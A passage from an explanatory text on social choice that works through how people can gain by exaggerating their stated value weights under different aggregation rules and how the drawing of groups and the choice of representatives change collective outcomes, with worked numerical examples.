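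In Zhang and colleagues' example, the American and Iraqi sides converged on respect for sovereignty as their main value, with human rights second. Two governments might well accept that ranking, but a dissident in either country might not. Any limits set by rights would have to be in place before the negotiation starts, or the parties could bargain them away. The experiments covered only seven of the 28 possible country pairs. They never included more than two parties at once, so they don't show what would happen if a third party could ally with one of the others.

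Real people can also deliberate, for example in citizens' assemblies. Abia and colleagues think this encourages voluntary compromise but is slow and produces results that are hard to repeat. Dominant speakers and pressure to agree can also distort it.

### Exaggerating on purpose

All these methods assume that people state their priorities honestly, but people have a reason to misstate them once their statements affect a decision. Suppose Ada and Dan alone decide about the friend, and the firm adds up their totals. With honest weights, the warning scores 1.24 and reporting scores 1.12. If Ada claims to care only about fairness, reporting wins by 1.395 to 1.145. Her claim would also change the choice under the Nash product from the warning to reporting.

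Dan can respond by claiming to care only about loyalty. The warning then wins again, with 1.2 against 1.0 for each of the other options. The decision is the same as if both had been honest, but the firm's records now falsely show two people who each care about only one value, and any advice based on those records will be wrong.

Distance rules differ in how much they reward exaggeration. In the group of five, the person at 0.8 gains nothing by reporting 1.0 if the firm uses the median. The same false report moves the average from 0.34 to 0.38 and the midpoint of the extremes from 0.50 to 0.60. The egalitarian rule, which uses that midpoint and is meant to protect outliers, therefore rewards exaggeration the most.

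The median protects less well against misreporting when there are several weights. The median of Ada, Ben and Cleo's weights is 0.25 for each value, which becomes one third after rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. If Ada reports a weight of 1 for fairness and 0 for the rest, the median for loyalty drops to 0.15. After rescaling, fairness gets 0.38, and the collective weights are closer to Ada's real ones than if she had reported honestly.

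Under the decentralised method, a higher reported weight also gives a person more influence. Raising a reported fairness weight from 0.60 to 0.90 makes the penalty for moving away from it 16 times as large. The limits on movement offer some protection against exaggerated weights, because someone who exaggerates too much may end up in a group alone.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule selects from three or more possible winners using only people's rankings, with no element of chance, then either somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking or one person always decides. The firm can still make lying harder by estimating weights from choices people made before they knew about the vote, and by not publishing running totals that show which lie would work.

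### Who defines the groups

Whoever divides people into groups can change the result of a vote, even if everyone votes honestly. Suppose nine employees vote on the handbook. Five want a private warning and four want a formal report, so a direct vote favours the warning. But suppose they are split into three teams with one ballot each. If two teams each have two supporters of the report and one of the warning, and the third has three supporters of the warning, the report wins by two to one.

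The European data show the same effect. When every country had equal influence, religiosity came out slightly ahead of permissiveness at $p = 1$, by 0.504 to 0.496. When Lera-Leri and colleagues weighted countries by population, permissiveness won by 0.556 to 0.444, because large countries such as Germany, France and Britain favoured it. At $p = ∞$, population made no difference, but the result still depended on which countries were included. Without Georgia, the most religious country would be Montenegro at 0.87, and the collective weight for religiosity would fall from 0.580 to 0.545.

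The choice of representatives matters too. In the negotiation experiments, each of eight cultural regions had one country as its representative, so Iraq represented the whole African-Islamic region. People who don't take part may have no representative. Abia and colleagues report that 137,622 people, about 6.5% of the city's population, voted in 2023 on Paris's participatory budget, one of the most successful of its kind.

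The firm can reduce this power by choosing the groups, each group's influence and the aggregation rule before anyone sees the answers. It can then repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices. For the friend's expenses, the warning wins by majority vote, sum, product and lowest total, so the firm can adopt it with some confidence. If a result changes when the firm counts people instead of teams, the firm should state in the handbook which it counted and why.
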